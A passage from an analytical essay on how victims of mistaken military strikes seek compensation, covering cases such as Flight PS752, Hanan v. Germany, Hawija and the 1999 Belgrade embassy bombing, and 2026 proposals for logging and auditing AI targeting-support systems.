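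In January 2024 the four states opened a second case, before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, accusing Iran of violating the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. The council rejected Iran's preliminary objections in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ, asking it to declare that the council lacks jurisdiction (ICJ, 2025). When the four filed their reply on 27 March 2026, more than six years after the crash, the parties were still arguing about who could hear the claim (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran*, 2026).

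The treaty a state sues under also affects what it can argue. The simplest complaint about PS752 is that a crew with a misaligned radar should not have been ready to fire while airliners were taking off. But the Montreal Convention mainly concerns intentional attacks and states' duties to prevent and prosecute them. In a future claim over faulty targeting software, the only treaty that gives a court jurisdiction might likewise not cover the most obvious failure.

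### Suing in a national court

The flour merchant's family might prefer to sue the attacking state in their own country, but state immunity normally prevents this. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue it in Italian courts, although Germany admitted the crimes. The judges treated immunity as a question of which court may hear a case, so how serious the conduct was made no difference.

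Canada and the United States make exceptions to state immunity for states they list as supporters of terrorism. An Ontario judge used the Canadian exception to award C$107 million, plus interest, to relatives of some PS752 victims. The judge had to treat the shooting as a deliberate act of terrorism, although the Canadian government's own forensic team had found no evidence of premeditation. An exception that depends on intent is poorly suited to victims of an error. The relatives must also still find Iranian assets that a court can seize.

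Victims can still sue in the attacking state's own courts, where immunity from foreign courts doesn't apply, but domestic law may block their claims. American law excludes negligence claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owners said this was a mistake and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding who was right, because it considered the decision to strike a political question unsuitable for judges.

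German law has also been of little help to victims' families. Abdul Hanan lost two sons, aged 8 and 12, in the 2009 strike on the fuel tankers. Germany's highest civil court rejected claims for compensation in 2016. It held that the ordinary law on officials' misconduct did not cover military operations abroad, and that Klein had not breached his duties in any case.

### *Hanan v. Germany*

Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not properly investigated the deaths. In 2021 its Grand Chamber held that the European Convention on Human Rights applied to that complaint even though the strike had happened in Afghanistan, because Germany had a duty under the law of war to investigate and it alone could prosecute its soldiers.

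Hanan then lost on the merits. German prosecutors had dropped the criminal case because Klein believed that only insurgents were near the tankers, and he had repeatedly asked for confirmation from an informant. The judges found the investigation adequate and noted that the parliamentary inquiry had exposed the case to public scrutiny. They did not decide whether the strike was lawful.

This gives relatives a right to a proper investigation, which for an AI-assisted strike should include the logs. But in the Chora case, the Dutch court held that the Convention's duty to investigate did not apply, and the Convention does not bind the United States. The European court has also been reluctant to judge the killings themselves when they happen in active fighting abroad. It refused to do so in 2021 for Russia's war with Georgia, but in 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down Flight MH17,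 so it may be becoming more willing to judge such killings.

### What a responsible state owes

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, make full reparation and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. In the warehouse case, stopping would mean withdrawing any other targets that rest on the same false entry. A useful assurance would commit the state to a particular change, such as taking a new image of every old target. In *LaGrand* (2001), after the United States had failed to tell two German prisoners of their right to consular help, the ICJ accepted an American programme of training and reminders as a sufficient assurance.

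Reparation first means restoring the earlier situation, for example by rebuilding a damaged building, but this is impossible when someone has died. Compensation covers losses that money can measure, including medical costs, lost income and grief. Satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology, addresses any remaining injury. When records are poor, a court may award a global sum. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm during its occupation and military activities there, although the evidence did not allow an exact count of the dead.

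When one state compensates another, international law does not generally require the injured state to pass the money on to the victims. Large programmes to compensate individuals need political support. The UN Compensation Commission paid $52.4 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but only because the Security Council created it and took a share of Iraq's oil revenue to fund it. The United States could veto any similar Security Council scheme for Minab.

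Most victims of mistaken strikes who are paid at all get a voluntary payment, made without an admission of liability. The money can arrive within weeks, and the family does not have to prove a breach, but the attacker sets the amount. For the 2015 hospital strike, the United States paid about $6,000 for each death, a small fraction of the average it paid per Iranian victim of Flight 655.

Basim Razzo's case shows how arbitrary compensation amounts can be. In September 2015 a coalition air strike on two houses in Mosul killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Analysts had mistaken the houses for an Islamic State headquarters. The United States offered Razzo a voluntary payment of $15,000, which he refused. After it emerged that Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs, the Netherlands voluntarily paid him about €1 million.

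The Dutch government has refused to pay individual victims of the Hawija attack. It considers the attack lawful and denies liability, but it has funded community projects worth nearly €4.5 million, promised another €10 million, and apologised in person early in 2026. In June, Defence Minister Dilan Yeşilgöz said that individual payments could set a precedent and would be hard to distribute without arbitrary choices (ANP's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026)). Opposition members answered that a compensation office in the city held victims' files that the ministry had never asked to see, and that the Netherlands had made voluntary payments to individuals in Afghanistan. Many survivors have also moved away, so community projects in Hawija don't help them. The risk of precedent is the government's stronger argument, but the payment to Razzo had already weakened it.

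In another Dutch error, F-16s killed seven civilians at a university complex in Mosul in March 2016, after incorrect American intelligence identified the complex as an Islamic State site. The ministry apologised and offered compensation a decade later, in March 2026, according to the families' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Just Security reports that the Dutch and American governments disagreed about the outcome of the investigation. The families therefore again depended on what one government would accept about another's data.

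### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy is the closest historical parallel to an error by a decision-support system, because every later check relied on the same false information. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the CIA proposed a strike on the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. An officer who had its street address but not its coordinates estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets. This method can help a soldier navigate but is far too imprecise for bombing. The maps did not show that the building there was the Chinese embassy.

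The embassy had moved there in 1996, and American diplomats had visited it. Nobody had entered the new address in the military and intelligence databases, which still placed the embassy across the river in the old city. When reviewers checked the target against their lists of protected sites, they found no conflict. They confirmed that the coordinates matched the file without confirming that the file identified the building correctly. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake and telephoned colleagues beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

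On 7 May an American B-2 bomber hit the embassy with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The arms agency was a few hundred metres away. President Clinton apologised, and in June an American envoy went to Beijing to explain the error. China called the explanation unconvincing. Some journalists later alleged that the attack was deliberate, which American officials denied.

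In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, describing the payment as voluntary and without legal liability. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. The following April, the CIA dismissed the employee who had located the target and reprimanded six others, including managers. It praised the officer who had raised doubts.

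No court convicted anyone. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to blame senior leaders because another agency had misinformed them. That reasoning protects anyone who relied on information from someone else, so it would also protect most users of a decision-support system.

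The victims nevertheless received an apology, an explanation and an agreed payment within three months. China is a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Washington wanted to repair the relationship. The families in Hawija had no such leverage. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, they did not know for four years which country had bombed them.

### Proposals for reform in 2026

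Some changes under discussion in 2026 would make future claims easier to investigate. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. This would bring decision-support systems under rules that now largely omit them. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

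*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls the House provision a start but argues that Congress should go further. Under its proposal, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the software's role. The idea resembles the "error budget" of software companies, which stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often.

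An enemy could exploit suspension to disable a useful system by faking a massacre or moving civilians next to a target. Suspension may also send analysts back to a slower, more error-prone method. A narrower rule would largely avoid these problems. After Minab, for example, the Pentagon could have stopped approving fixed targets whose images were old while continuing to use Maven for everything else.

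The Dutch defence ministry has promised to tell parliament at the start of each new operation how much Dutch intelligence will be available, and to involve legal and intelligence experts in approving every strike, according to Just Security. Members of parliament have also asked for a standing fund for civilian victims. A duty to notify victims would help too, since they can't claim compensation without knowing who attacked them.

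Cost is a weak objection to logging. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each record takes up 20 megabytes, a year's records come to about 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping two gigabytes of video with each record would raise the total to about 740 terabytes, which would still cost far less to store than a single cruise missile costs. Independent audit costs more because it needs people. If auditors spent three hours on each of one in a hundred recommendations, they would need 30 hours of work a day, or about four full-time staff. An incident report should cost less than an audit if the logs already exist.

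Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a complete archive of targeting decisions would be valuable to any foreign spy. But an inspector general or a judge with security clearance could audit the logs, and a government could publish a summary without naming its sources. A ministry could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a court. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered the log.
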